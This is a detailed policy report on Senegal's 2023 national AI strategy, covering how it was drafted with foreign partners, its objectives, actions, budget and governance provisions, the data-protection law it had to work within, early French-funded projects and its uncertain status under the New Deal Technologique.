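# Senegal's 2023 national artificial intelligence strategy and its implementation

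## How the strategy came to be written, 2016 to 2023

The *Stratégie nationale et feuille de route du Sénégal sur l'Intelligence Artificielle* is Senegal's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). Officials also call it SNIA or SDIA. The Ministry of Communication, Telecommunications and Digital Economy published it in 2023, and it runs to 2028. The ministry, called the digital ministry below, has since changed its name. The strategy sets out a vision and objectives, and its roadmap turns six strategic orientations into 52 actions. The count of actions comes from *Senegal National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Road Map* (2026), an entry in the AI policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

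### The plans it had to fit

In 2023 all public policy in Senegal followed one development plan, President Macky Sall's Plan Sénégal Émergent (PSE), which had three axes: inclusive growth, human development and good governance. The Government of Senegal's *Stratégie Nationale des Données du Sénégal*, the summary of a sister strategy on data, calls the PSE the sole frame of reference for the country's public policies and shows how the data strategy's vision matches the plan's axes. The AI strategy took the same approach. Its first objective was to make AI a catalyst for the PSE, which tied the strategy to one president's plan.

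Below the PSE came Sénégal Numérique 2025 (SN2025), the national digital strategy for 2016 to 2025. Its slogan was digital technology for everyone and for every use by 2025, with a dynamic private sector. More concretely, the government wanted it to drive growth, improve the business climate and create a large number of direct and indirect jobs. Progress was slow, and in 2019 the government revised the plan, according to Fofana, Niang and colleagues (2024), in *Revue documentaire sur les cadres politiques, juridiques et éthiques de l'intelligence artificielle*, a review of AI policy and law in four West African countries. The revised SN2025 had four axes:

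- open and affordable access to digital services;
- a connected administration at the service of citizens and businesses;
- an innovative digital industry that creates value;
- the spread of digital tools through the priority sectors of the economy.

Three prerequisites supported these axes: a legal and institutional framework, human capital, and a framework of trust. The strategy comprised 28 reforms and 69 projects, according to *New Deal Technologique* (2025), the digital strategy that the next government replaced it with.

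AI hardly figured in any of this. Fofana and colleagues judge that the 2019 revision took moderate account of emerging technologies and AI, which seems generous given their evidence. Their one example is a set of training modules in big data, cloud computing and the internet of things, listed under human capital. Those skills are useful to people who build AI systems, but teaching them falls well short of an AI policy.

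Senegal joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) before it had a national strategy. The partnership's ministers welcomed it as a new member in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, together with Argentina, Serbia and Türkiye. The ministers' declaration (GPAI, 2022) gives the date, and a session report from the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF, 2022) confirms it. Canada and France conceived the partnership during their G7 presidencies. It started in 2020 with 15 members and had 29 after the Tokyo meeting. Its experts run applied projects on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

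Members of the partnership endorse the OECD's recommendation on AI, a non-binding text on human-centred and trustworthy use of the technology. Membership is voluntary and rests on no treaty, so joining gave Senegal a set of principles and a network of experts but no duty to write its own strategy. The government still draws attention to its membership. *Governance, sovereign infrastructure and skills development* (2026), a paper Senegal submitted to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the country in its abstract as the partnership's first African member.

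### The data strategy, from March 2023

The digital ministry worked on a national data strategy before it turned to AI. In late March 2023 it held a two-day consultative workshop with Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital policy, and GIZ, the German government's agency for international cooperation (ITWeb Africa, *Senegal teams up with Smart Africa to draw digital roadmap*, 2023). At the opening in Dakar, Smart Africa's director general, Lacina Koné, called data "the new oil" and said that Africa's digital sovereignty depended on managing it (Communications Africa, *Senegal develops its national data strategy with Smart Africa and GIZ*).

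Data-Pop Alliance, a non-profit that works on data and development, states in *Development of Senegal's National Data Strategy* that it led the development work with Smart Africa and GIZ, under the ministry's authority. It was asked to identify the measures Senegal needed and propose a roadmap for them. The measures were meant to help the digital sector use data for growth, promote innovation and data skills, and encourage exchange across African borders while respecting privacy and human rights.

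GIZ took part through a programme on the data economy. The German development ministry (BMZ) and the European Commission supported that programme, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *Recap* of the ceremony at which the digital ministry presented the strategy. The recap gives no amounts.

The finished national data strategy contains 59 actions to be carried out by 2028. Eight concern regulation, nine infrastructure, 25 the use of data in particular sectors, and 17 skills and what the strategy calls a new culture of data. Two of the eight regulatory actions deal with AI. Under the first, the digital ministry was to ensure that the rules on data favoured AI, either by amending the existing law or through a new one. The expected results included a committee to oversee the ethics of AI applications or to monitor them. The second action was to draw up a national strategy on AI ("Elaborer une stratégie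 nationale sur l'IA"). The ministry was to lead this too, with other ministries, the state's digital company, the national statistics agency, start-ups and private firms taking part.

On paper, the AI strategy is one of the 59 actions of the data strategy, because machine-learning systems need data to learn from. The Government of Senegal listed access to reliable, good-quality data among the problems it still had to solve. It also noted that the country had no rules on AI and that its 2008 law on personal data needed updating. Fofana and colleagues describe the link between the two strategies as deliberate. Both strategies include an ethics committee and a "data lake", meaning a common store for data from many bodies. Some of what the AI strategy offers therefore depended on work that the ministry had already scheduled under the data strategy.

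### The workshop of July 2023 and the foreign partners

The first dated step towards the AI strategy itself was a workshop in Dakar on 12 July 2023, titled "Artificial Intelligence for actors in the digital ecosystem in Senegal". BMZ Digital.Global's *Workshop AI Capacity Building* (2023) describes it as a first awareness workshop that aimed to reach agreement on an AI roadmap to boost the economy. The digital ministry ran it with support from GIZ and in collaboration with Expertise France, the French state's technical cooperation agency, and the Digital for Development (D4D) Hub, through which the European Union and its member states coordinate their digital work with partner countries.

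A single day leaves little time to agree a roadmap as well as raise awareness, so most of the drafting presumably happened elsewhere, and the evidence points to French involvement. In Socialnetlink's *Le Sénégal trace sa voie vers un futur numérique avec l'IA* (2025), Mathieu Bécue said that Expertise France had been "fortement impliquée" (heavily involved) in drawing up the strategy in 2023, in consultation with the ministry. Bécue handles cooperation on innovation and the digital economy at the French embassy in Dakar, which then looked for ways to support the first activities on the roadmap. This led to the embassy's Sen Hub IA programme in 2024.

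Expertise France describes its role similarly in the Paris Peace Forum's *Stratégie Nationale IA du Sénégal* (2025), presenting its project as support for both developing the strategy and putting it into practice. Both accounts come from the French side, which has an interest in claiming a prominent role, but they fit the German record of the July workshop and nothing contradicts them.

Enabel, Belgium's development agency, may also have had some part in preparing the strategy for publication, though the evidence, a file name, is thin. Fofana and colleagues cite the strategy from a file named "Enabel_Strategie IA Senegal_V1.indd", and the .indd extension belongs to a page-layout program.

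The partners' spending on the AI strategy is less clear than their activities. BMZ Digital.Global gives no cost for the July workshop or breakdown of how the three supporting bodies shared it. Bécue gave no figure for the French share of the drafting. German and European support for the data strategy is documented, but assuming the same arrangement for the AI strategy would be a guess.

One Senegalese official, Aissatou Jeanne Ndiaye, was involved in all these steps. An IT engineer, she was the digital ministry's director of information and communication technologies. According to ID4Africa's *Aissatou Jeanne Ndiaye*, she led the development of both the data strategy and the AI strategy. The profile also credits her with an assessment of Senegal's maturity in AI ethics and with the update of the cybersecurity strategy.

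### The debate of September 2023

On 12 and 13 September 2023 the draft reached a wider audience at the Rentrée Numérique, an annual conference that the Dakar digitisation company GAINDE 2000 organises for the public and private sectors. AI dominated the debates that year, according to the International Trade Centre's *Rentrée Numérique 2023* (2023). Ndiaye attended and gave the newspaper *L'AS* an interview that appears in SenePlus' *L'IA est un monde ou on n'est pas oblige d'etre un pays*. The interview is undated, but her references to two days of discussion on AI and to a strategy still open to changes fit the 2023 conference.

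Ndiaye's account of the strategy is the most candid by anyone who worked on it. She said the state had drawn up the strategy with the whole digital sector and would now add the recommendations from the conference. The three priorities "for the moment" were agriculture, spatial data and urban mobility. She stressed that they were provisional, because the digital ministry had yet to present its work to the contributors, who might name other urgent needs. The ministry also could not work on urban mobility alone, she said, because her colleagues would have to secure the transport ministry's support and interest.

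She named several obstacles. AI is expensive, and the money had not yet been found. Reliable data was also a problem. The state is the country's largest supplier of data, but its departments did not share what they held and kept asking citizens for documents the state itself had issued. She returned most often to the lack of coordination. Companies, researchers and public bodies had each started on AI separately, before the state did, and she argued that each would have to give up some power to work together. The OECD summary of the finished strategy also describes the sector as dynamic but fragmented, with no national framework to coordinate it.

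For the state's own use of AI, Ndiaye wanted to train decision-makers first and then apply the technology in the priority sectors. She hoped most of all that it would solve the problem of language. Senegalese officials and firms work in languages that are not their mother tongues, which shuts some people out, and she thought machine translation could help include them.

Ndiaye was more confident on other points than the evidence allowed. She denied that Senegal had fallen behind and put SN2025 at 70 percent complete. She also said that skills were not a problem and that infrastructure was "settled". The data strategy, whose development she had led only months before, is more cautious. It says that some regions still had poorer internet access and poorer connections, and that new technologies, including AI, would require data infrastructure to keep expanding across the whole country. Officials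 have reasons to sound optimistic at public events, so her remarks about money and coordination, which ran against that interest, deserve more weight.

It is hard to judge how much the public shaped the final text. The OECD entry, which Senegal's own contact point supplied in April 2026, lists consultations with experts, stakeholders and the public, but only as standard categories, without dates or numbers of participants. The July workshop and the September conference are the only dated events, and both brought together people who already worked in the digital sector.

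### Publication and legal standing

If the text was still open to changes in mid-September and the OECD's year of publication is right, the ministry must have issued the final version in the last months of 2023. Fofana and colleagues confirmed in July 2024 that Senegal had "drawn up and published" its AI strategy.

The strategy's publication is well documented, but its formal adoption is not. Neither Fofana and colleagues nor the OECD mentions a decree, a decision by the Council of Ministers (the president's cabinet) or a launch ceremony. In its 2026 paper to the ITU, the government describes the strategy as "led by" the digital ministry and cites no legal act, at least in the abstract. Fofana and colleagues write that Senegal "adopted" its cybersecurity strategy for 2017 to 2022 but don't use that word for the AI strategy, though they may not have intended the distinction. A decision to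 adopt the AI strategy could also have gone unreported.

Benin's digital ministry also consulted interested parties when writing its strategy for AI and big data up to 2027, but it then took the text to the cabinet. The Council of Ministers adopted it on 18 January 2023, according to the Beninese Ministère du Numérique et de la Digitalisation and Digital Watch's *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence and Big Data (SNIAM) of Benin*.

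Cabinet approval records that the other ministers have agreed to a strategy, though it does not make the strategy law or guarantee money. Ndiaye said she needed that agreement from the transport ministry. Without cabinet approval, the digital ministry could publish actions in agriculture, health or transport, but it had to persuade each department separately to take part.

An official act would also have established a definitive text. Fofana and colleagues count four strategic orientations and 56 actions in the AI strategy, while the OECD counts six and 52. Fofana and colleagues cite a file labelled "V1", so they may have worked from an earlier version, but no decree has the strategy annexed to it, so there is no official text to check against.

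## What the strategy promises: objectives, actions, sectors and rules

The AI strategy has three levels: four objectives, six strategic orientations and the 52 actions of the roadmap. The full text is not readily available, so any account of its contents rests on two summaries, one from the OECD and one from Fofana and colleagues, who cite the strategy directly. The summaries give different counts, partly because they use different headings. Fofana and colleagues list confidence in AI and AI as everyone's business as one orientation, while the OECD lists them as two, and they don't give the national AI cluster its own heading. The two summaries probably arrange much the same content differently, but that doesn't explain the four extra actions.

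Both summaries describe a vision of ethical and trustworthy AI by 2028. In the wording that Fofana and colleagues quote, AI was to be a catalyst for the PSE, youth employment, economic performance, public sector reform, national sovereignty and the country's attractiveness. This list of goals is broad and does not rank them.

### The four objectives

The OECD gives the objectives' French titles, and Fofana and colleagues explain what each one means:

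- *L'IA catalyseur du PSE* (AI as a catalyst for the PSE): AI was to drive the digital economy and, through it, the national development plan.
- *IA for Good* (AI for good): Senegal would direct AI first towards better living conditions and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.
- *Ubuntu sur l'IA et Sénégal exemplaire* (Ubuntu on AI, and an exemplary Senegal): the country would lead a technological partnership in its region. "Ubuntu" is a southern African word for shared humanity, and the OECD reads the title as a promise of West African solidarity.
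- *L'IA en toute confiance* (AI in full confidence): AI in Senegal had to be trustworthy.

Only the second objective gives some uses of AI priority over others, and only in very broad terms. The third objective combines solidarity with leadership, but neighbouring governments may not see the two as the same.

### The six orientations and their actions

Neither summary lists the actions under each orientation or names the body responsible for each action, though most of the actions they mention fit an orientation by subject. The Government of Senegal's summary of the data strategy names a lead body for most of that strategy's measures. Where the two strategies overlap, the same bodies would probably have done the work, though these assignments do not formally apply to the AI strategy.

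Under *capital humain* (human capital), the ministry wanted to train about 90,000 Senegalese in data science and AI by 2028, at every level from decision-makers to students. It also planned a national institute for AI research and training. Fofana and colleagues mention an AI campus, which may be the same project, and a chair in "artificial intelligence and digital sovereignty" that several universities would share.

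The OECD's *AI initiatives from Senegal* gives 2024 as the strategy's start year, which leaves five years to train 90,000 people, an average of 18,000 a year. Whether that is realistic depends on what counts as training, which the summaries don't define. A half-day briefing for a senior official and a two-year master's degree could each add one person to the total. Senegal did have some training to build on. A companion study, *Diagnostic du cadre politique, juridique et éthique relatif à l'intelligence artificielle* (Fofana, Niang and colleagues, 2024), mentions a master's degree in AI at the Université Virtuelle du Sénégal, the country's online public university. The target still looks modest beside that of the data strategy, under which the higher education ministry was to train a million young people for jobs in data.

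*From Lab to Market* (the original title is in English) is meant to address the complaint that researchers, entrepreneurs, investors and public authorities had no structure for working together. The ministry promised dedicated public funding for AI research and start-ups, and a special AI programme under the Startup Act, Senegal's law on young companies. Neither summary gives the amount of funding.

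Fofana and colleagues cite two Senegalese examples from the strategy. The start-up XAIL built a system to detect brain cancer early from radiographic images and received its first funding from Villgro Africa, an incubator. Djehuty, a mobile app that uses AI to teach children handwriting, won a place in 2021 among 100 projects worldwide that applied AI to the Sustainable Development Goals. Both projects show that local teams could produce working ideas. XAIL also shows why public money might matter, since its first funding did not come from the state.

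To give start-ups data as well, the strategy provides for a data lake that combines public and private data, arranged by sector. The data strategy makes Sénégal Numérique SA, the state's digital company, responsible for a similar store, to be housed in the national data centre. Its partners were to include the national statistics agency and Sonatel, the country's main telecoms operator. Each sector would have its own space in a national cloud. The higher education ministry was to bring into service a supercomputer that Senegal had already bought, and open it to users, including start-ups and private firms.

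The third orientation, *Cluster Sénégal IA*, addresses the fragmentation of the sector most directly. A cluster is a formal grouping of firms, laboratories, investors and public bodies working in one field. The ministry aimed to "constitute" this one by the end of 2025, the only deadline before 2028 in either summary. That aim is easy to meet, since a signed set of statutes might be enough, and the summaries give no number of members, budget or programme of work by which to judge the cluster.

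The summaries mention the ambition to create a *Hub IA régional Ouest Africain* (West African regional AI hub) but list no concrete actions for it. Expertise France's project description for the Paris Peace Forum is no more specific, referring to regional synergies and an exemplary hub. The economic case is clearer in the data strategy, where the Government of Senegal argues that common rules in the region would let data cross borders and firms reach larger markets. Senegal also had competition for the role from Côte d'Ivoire, whose digital strategy for 2021 to 2025, as Fofana and colleagues describe it, aimed to make that country a hub and a leader in innovation.

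*L'IA est l'affaire de tous* (AI is everyone's business) responds to the gap between town and country, which the ministry feared AI would widen if nobody acted. SenePlus' *Intelligence artificielle, quelle stratégie pour le Sénégal ?* (2025) also lists reducing unequal access to AI among the strategy's aims. Training at every professional level would help, but it might not reach farmers or people outside formal employment. The data strategy includes public awareness campaigns, led by Sénégal Numérique SA and the digital ministry, which can explain a technology to people in rural areas without giving them internet access.

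The last orientation shares its title with the fourth objective, *L'IA en toute confiance*, and presumably contains the rules and oversight bodies discussed below.

### Sectors, money and indicators

Neither summary names the sectors that the final text favours, so it is unclear whether the strategy kept the provisional priorities of September 2023, which were agriculture, spatial data and urban mobility. Its six orientations are organised by function, such as training, research and regulation, rather than by sector. The strategy cites XAIL and Djehuty, which come from health and education, as examples, but that is weak evidence that those sectors are priorities.

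The data strategy is a better clue to how the ministry might have divided the data lake. It has measures for telecommunications, agriculture, education, the environment, health, tourism, transport, statistics and mining, with the most for agriculture. Several of the agricultural measures are just for better sharing of farm data among the bodies that already collect it. If the AI strategy followed the same list, it covered most of the economy and favoured no sector strongly.

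Fofana and colleagues report a priority roadmap, divided into waves, with a budget of 6.7 billion for the first two years, 2024 and 2025. They don't name the currency, but it is almost certainly the CFA franc, which makes the sum about €10 million. That averages roughly €180,000 for each of the 56 actions they count. The early waves probably covered fewer actions, which would raise the average, but €10 million would still be a small sum to divide among a campus, a research institute and a fund for start-ups.

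The strategy's budget is only an estimate of cost. Neither summary gives the source of the 6.7 billion, the foreign partners' share, or the cost of the years from 2026 to 2028. Senegal was still ahead of Mauritius in having a figure, since Mauritius's AI strategy had no explicit funding of its own, according to Fofana and colleagues.

The summaries contain two commitments that an outsider could check against a number or a date: 90,000 people trained by 2028 and a cluster by the end of 2025. Most of the others are promises to create institutions, so an outsider could check only whether they exist. The data strategy includes monitoring and evaluation indicators, but neither summary mentions an equivalent set for AI. Without one, the ministry could report creating a fund or a data lake without having to show that anybody used it.

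### The governance and ethics provisions

The ministry wanted a flexible, balanced regulatory framework that fitted Senegal's values and the relevant regional and international texts. The OECD lists two institutions and three tools.

The institutions are an AI governance body and a national ethics committee. Their names suggest that the first would coordinate policy or supervise the sector, and the second would advise on which uses are acceptable. The summary does not give either body's powers, membership or place in government. Responsibilities needed to be divided carefully because the data strategy already provided for its own AI committee and a data governance authority with its own finances and the power to enforce the law. Under the two strategies, an AI developer could have had to deal with four or five bodies, including the existing data protection regulator.

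The first tool is the regulatory sandbox, which lets firms test a product under a regulator's supervision before all the usual rules apply. For example, a hospital and a start-up might try a diagnostic system on a limited number of patients while the regulator watches the results and decides which rules the product needs.

High-risk systems would require an impact assessment, in which the organisation behind a system sets out in advance whom the system could harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do to prevent this. The summary doesn't define "high-risk", so it is unclear which systems would need an assessment. Many public uses of AI fall somewhere between a system that recommends music and one that decides who receives a loan.

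The third tool, "compliance nomenclatures", is the least clear. The phrase probably means standard lists of requirements that a developer or an official could use to check a system. Fofana and colleagues add a related action, a guide to AI regulation based on national, African and international standards.

### The law in force in 2023

Senegal had no rules specific to AI, but Fofana and colleagues conclude that its existing digital laws could apply. The country passed these laws as a package in 2008, covering the information society, electronic transactions, cybercrime, personal data and copyright.

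The most important law for AI is Law 2008-12 of 25 January 2008, on the protection of personal data. It covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, and it binds individuals, companies, local authorities and the state. It also applies to organisations based abroad that process data with equipment in Senegal, unless the data only passes through the country. The law covers data processing for public security, defence and criminal investigation, but exempts temporary technical copies and purely personal or household use.

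The law relies mainly on checks before data processing begins. Depending on the case, an organisation must declare the processing, obtain authorisation or seek an opinion. It must then process the data fairly, transparently and confidentially. Organisations that fail in these duties face sanctions. People have the right to access their data and to have it corrected or deleted. An independent regulator, the Commission des données personnelles (CDP), applies the law and checks compliance.

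A company that trained a model on Senegalese patients' records in 2023 therefore already had legal duties. The law dealt less well with problems specific to AI. According to Fofana and colleagues, it does not require anyone to assess the impact of a high-risk system. Senegal had begun to revise the law by July 2024. The country is also a party to Convention 108, the Council of Europe's treaty on personal data.

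The law also had gaps outside data protection. The copyright law assumes a human creator, so it doesn't settle who owns a work that an AI system produces with almost no human input. Fofana and colleagues' *Diagnostic* also lists insufficient rules on opening up public data among the limits of the law in the four countries it covers. This gap is directly relevant to the data lake.

### Too protective, or not protective enough?

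The strategy contains two complaints about these laws. According to the OECD, the ministry found that the legislation, largely conceived more than a decade earlier, took too little account of AI-specific ethical principles and left legal gaps. It also found the rules too protective and not geared enough to innovation. These complaints are hard to resolve together, because filling the gaps would mean adding rules while the ministry already considered the existing ones too protective.

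Most of the promised safeguards address the first complaint. Impact assessments, compliance lists and new oversight bodies would all add to a developer's work, and only the sandboxes offer clear relief. Simply adding the new duties on top of the 2008 law would have made the problem worse by the ministry's own standard, because a firm with a medical AI product would have had to complete the old formalities with the CDP, write an impact assessment and satisfy a compliance list.

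The two aims can fit together if new duties replace old ones. Mauritius did this in its 2017 data protection law, which Fofana and colleagues also review. Organisations there register with the data protection office but do not have to file declarations or obtain authorisations. They check their own compliance and must carry out an impact assessment only where processing is likely to create a high risk for people's rights. Kenya's 2019 law requires similar assessments. Under the Mauritian model, most firms face fewer checks in advance, and the riskiest projects are examined more closely. However, the regulator has more to check afterwards, because firms that assess themselves have an interest in finding little risk.

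Regional law limited how far Senegal could copy Mauritius. A 2010 act of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) on personal data provides for the same three formalities as Senegal's law: declaration, authorisation and opinion. The ministry wanted its AI rules to match regional texts, but this one supports the approach the ministry seems to have found too protective. Dropping the formalities outright could have put Senegal at odds with ECOWAS, so simplifying them for low-risk uses would have been safer.

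The summaries do not show how far the 2008 law held back innovation. Neither gives an example of a product that the CDP blocked or delayed, so the complaint may reflect what firms told the ministry, a general belief that regulation is a burden, or real cases that the summaries omit. The data strategy instead proposes measures to strengthen privacy. It also assigns the updating of the 2008 law to the CDP, which is unlikely to favour a much weaker law because its task is to protect people's data.

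Outside government, the Senegalese digital lawyer Emmanuel Diokh also argued for both innovation and regulation. He told SenePlus in 2025 that the country should encourage research and local skills, but urgently needed suitable rules to protect human dignity and personal data and to prevent abuses such as deepfakes. He cited a fake image or video that placed the member of parliament Guy Marius Sagna in Mecca and deceived even journalists. This example supports the complaint that the rules have gaps more than the complaint that they are too protective, although existing criminal or civil law might cover some deepfakes.

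### What would need a law

The strategy binds nobody outside government. A ministry can generally organise its own services, publish guidance and appoint advisers, but it needs legislation to impose new duties and penalties on private firms or to exempt them from existing legal duties. On that basis, the strategy's provisions divide roughly as follows.

| Provision | Possible without a new law | Would need legislation |
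|---|---|---|
| National ethics committee | Advice to ministers and the public | Power to stop a system or demand information from firms |
| AI governance body | Coordination between ministries | Power to inspect, give orders and impose fines |
| Impact assessments | Assessments of the state's own systems | A duty on private developers and users |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Supervised tests within existing rules | Exemption from duties under the 2008 law |
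| Compliance lists and guide | Publication as voluntary guidance | Mandatory compliance, with sanctions |
| Data lake | Pooling of public data, within the 2008 law | Compulsory contributions from private firms |

Sandboxes are the provision most clearly meant to help innovators, and voluntary tests could begin quickly. But a test that uses personal data still falls under the 2008 law, and Fofana and colleagues mention no exemption for experiments. Without an amendment, a start-up in a sandbox might get advice and supervision but little relief from the law's requirements.

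Under the data strategy, the digital ministry was to draft a new data law that would also regulate emerging technologies such as AI, and the CDP was to update the 2008 law. Either law could have included impact assessments and sandboxes, provided the two bodies agreed on which one.

Even a law might not have produced a working regulator at once. Senegal's law on cryptology, passed in August 2008, created a national commission to apply it, but the decree setting out the commission's membership, powers and working methods came only in September 2010. A similar delay for an AI body would have taken up more than two of the strategy's five years.

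## First projects and a change of government, 2024 to 2025

The first documented funding for the roadmap came from France, just after the government behind the roadmap had left office. Bassirou Diomaye Faye won the presidential election in March 2024 and became president in April. In May the French embassy in Dakar started Sen Hub IA, a programme to fund the roadmap's first activities. *20-Years Senegal Reporting*, the Government of Senegal's report to the ITU on two decades of digital policy, dates the pilot to 2023. The embassy's date is more credible because the embassy funds the programme and names the month. The government's report is also inconsistent about dates, placing the launch of the government's own digital strategy in both 2023 and 2025.

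The Ministry of Communication's *Compte administratif 2023*, which covers the AI strategy's first year, lists data centres, press cards and postal reform among the year's results but does not mention AI. The ministry's digital economy programme spent 9.3 billion CFA francs (about €14 million) that year. The AI roadmap's budget for 2024 and 2025 was 6.7 billion, or more than a third of that amount per year.

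### Sen Hub IA

In Socialnetlink's May 2025 magazine, Mathieu Bécue of the French embassy said that the Sen Hub IA programme aims to train people in data science and AI, encourage companies and public bodies to use AI, and support start-ups and the groups around them. He said that Senegal's own AI community had proposed and approved every activity.

The training begins with summer schools on generative AI for teacher-researchers, which the embassy designed with an association of Senegalese computing researchers. The first took place in April 2025 at Université Cheikh Anta Diop in Dakar, and the programme planned to reach more than 150 teacher-researchers. Nearly 200 graduates were to take certificate courses to become data analysts, data scientists or deep-learning engineers. The embassy was also compiling the country's first directory of courses in these fields.

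To get AI into use, the programme planned about 100 grants for companies and public bodies that hire graduates to build prototypes. This may be its most practical measure, because organisations that want to try AI get the staff they need to build it, and graduates get work experience.

Even if nobody took part twice, these three activities would reach about 450 people, or 0.5 percent of the strategy's target of training 90,000 people by 2028. Teachers pass on what they learn, so the eventual effect could be larger. Bécue gave no total budget and expected activities to continue until 2026 or 2027.

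### AI Hub Sénégal and the language data

The embassy chose a Senegalese association, AI Hub Sénégal, to carry out many of the activities, and helps pay its running costs. The hub brings together Galsen AI, a volunteer community founded in 2018, the Senegalese AI association, the Institut des Algorithmes du Sénégal and a network for women in machine learning. The hub's co-founder Daouda Tandiang Djiba told Socialnetlink that too many groups were doing similar work for the same people, while researchers, start-ups and companies remained separate from one another. The hub therefore resembles the national cluster that the ministry wanted by the end of 2025, although Bécue did not call it that.

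Djiba said that Galsen AI had taken part in drafting the strategy. Some of the people who helped write the roadmap and propose the activities now also carry them out. They know the field but are poorly placed to judge their own results. Bécue acknowledged that the hub would have to prove itself and promised an evaluation before any expansion. Accrue's *Lancement*, an event listing, gives the launch date as 26 August 2025. If that is right, the hub was operating long before its formal opening.

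The hub's most ambitious task is to create a data lake for translation between French, regional languages such as Wolof, Pulaar and Serer, and local ones such as Noon, Mancagne and Bassari. The data would come from existing producers and new collection campaigns. AI Hub Sénégal would manage the data lake at first and open it to as many users as possible. The project is much narrower than the store of public and private data planned in the strategy, but it addresses the language problem that the ministry's technology director had most wanted AI to solve.

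The start-up Andakia makes AWA, a voice assistant that understands and speaks Wolof. Alioune Badara Mbengue, who runs the company, told Socialnetlink that when the work began he could find less than 100 hours of annotated Wolof audio online, whereas OpenAI had trained its speech recognition system Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings in many languages. Andakia had to collect and annotate hundreds of hours itself. A shared collection of annotated recordings would save the next company from repeating that work.

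Sen Hub IA also planned to support about twenty start-ups. Djiba said each would get €5,000 to €10,000 in seed money, enough to hire a technical specialist for a time, rent computing power or collect data. The total would be about €100,000 to €200,000. Bécue described the scheme as still under discussion, so the money had probably not reached any company by May 2025.

A second foreign project overlaps with this one. GIZ's *Goin' Digital* (2025) describes a €13.7 million programme that GIZ and Expertise France run together from 2024 to 2027. GIZ handles €12 million, with €8.5 million from the German development ministry and €3.5 million from the EU. Most of the project concerns general digital policy and inclusion, but Expertise France uses its part to train public officials in AI and help 20 start-ups develop AI products. It is unclear whether these are the same 20 start-ups planned for Sen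 Hub IA.

### Taouey, the national supercomputer

Senegal had owned a supercomputer for years before the roadmap. In January 2019 the higher education minister announced its purchase from the French company Atos, Ecofin Agency (2019) reported. It was to be installed in Diamniadio, a new town near Dakar, with a capacity of about 320 teraflops, or 320 trillion calculations per second. The minister linked it to the PSE through work on agriculture, water and mining. According to Fudan University, Seydina Ndiaye, who coordinated the purchase and deployment, also heads the Senegalese AI association and supported the design of the AI strategy.

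Senegal owned the machine, but not many people could use it, so the embassy set up a separate project, Go Taouey, with CINERI, the public body in charge of the computer. The project supported research calculations by selected university teams in health and the environment, gave start-ups access to test or develop services, and promoted the machine in universities. Bécue said the project was meant to bring the computer into operation faster, which suggests that much of its capacity had gone unused.

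He gave no figures for users or computing hours. In the same magazine, Galsen AI's general manager, Derguene Mbaye, still called access to computing power a major difficulty and spoke of the supercomputer as a future asset. In his editorial, Ismaïla Camara asked for a supercomputer that worked at all times. The new government's digital minister, Alioune Sall, presented plans for a supercomputer to serve the wider region when he visited Nvidia's headquarters with President Faye (SenePlus' *Le Sénégal signe un protocole d'accord avec Google*).

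### New plans for a new president

The change of president ended both plans that the AI strategy came under. Sénégal 2050, the new government's long-term development agenda, replaced the PSE in 2024. The Government of Senegal told the ITU that the agenda deals better than the PSE with AI, data-driven government and cybersecurity. The AI strategy's first objective now referred to a plan that no longer guided policy. Expertise France still described the strategy as aligned with the PSE in its Paris Peace Forum entry for the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

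Officials continued to support AI. At the Rentrée Numérique in September 2024, Bitilokho Ndiaye, who promotes the digital economy at the ministry, said the country had "already turned towards AI" and needed to move faster (Quenum, 2024, *Senegal Seeks Education Reform to Keep Up with AI*). In December, Prime Minister Ousmane Sonko announced that AI would enter school and university curricula (Bantu Gazette, *Senegal to Integrate AI into Education Curricula, Boost Science and Technology Engagement*).

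On 24 February 2025, Faye launched the New Deal Technologique to replace SN2025. It has four axes: digital sovereignty, digital public services, the digital economy and African leadership. The Government of Senegal's brochure *New Deal Technologique Horizon 2034* sets out 12 programmes and 50 priority projects over ten years. The government put the cost at 1,105 billion CFA francs (about €1.7 billion), of which 155 billion was still unfunded. A 20-member council for the New Deal includes the AI specialist Moustapha Cissé, according to Launch Base Africa's *Senegal Enlists Executives from Tech Startups InTouch, Wave, Others* (2025).

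### AI in the New Deal Technologique

The brochure has a section on AI under the digital economy and includes AI in its plans for schools and the civil service. It does not mention the 2023 strategy by name, but much of the content is similar to the strategy's.

| Orientation in the AI strategy | Nearest equivalent in the New Deal |
|---|---|
| Human capital | Short courses and certificates in AI, and centres of excellence |
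| From Lab to Market | The same English title, applied to farming, health, climate and the informal sector |
| Cluster Sénégal IA | Cooperation between start-ups, researchers and industry, without a named cluster |
| West African regional AI hub | A regional technology hub, not limited to AI |
| AI is everyone's business | AI "for all and by all" |
| AI in full confidence | A national regulatory and ethical framework for AI |

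The drafters probably consulted the earlier strategy, since they reused "From Lab to Market", but they left out its more specific safeguards, including regulatory sandboxes and impact assessments for high-risk systems. None of the 12 programmes is devoted to AI, and none of the 2034 targets measures it, so AI has no visible budget of its own.

The main institutional change is a planned central body for both cybersecurity and AI. The government wanted to pool resources and encourage cooperation between the two fields, which makes sense in a country short of specialists. But a body focused on defending networks might have little time for questions such as whether an algorithm treats loan applicants fairly. The brochure gives no opening date for the body and no description of its legal powers.

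The government told the ITU that it would set up an independent national committee on digital ethics and adopt a charter covering AI. Responsibility for AI ethics may therefore fall to a separate body. The government also admitted that Senegal had no national framework for the ethics of AI or algorithms, two years after the AI strategy had promised one. However, the same report's summary lists the adoption of a digital ethics charter as one of the country's achievements.

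The status of the 2023 strategy is equally uncertain. In a presentation of the New Deal, the Government of Senegal lists it (2023 to 2028) among the previous government's initiatives and says that the objectives of these strategies are far from met, but the only evidence it gives concerns SN2025. In the ITU report, the government writes that Senegal "adopted" the AI strategy in 2023, without citing a legal act, and elsewhere lists it as "ongoing". "Ongoing" could mean that work was continuing on the strategy's actions or on its text. The new government had therefore neither repealed the strategy nor clearly made it part of the New Deal.

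### How much of SN2025 was finished?

The new government's case against SN2025 is that, by its count, its predecessors had carried out only 12 percent of the 69 projects and 36 percent of the 28 reforms, or 19 percent of the strategy overall. That is about 8 projects and 10 reforms. Since 18 of 97 items is about 19 percent, the ministry seems to have counted finished items and given each the same weight, whether it was a new decree or a national fibre network.

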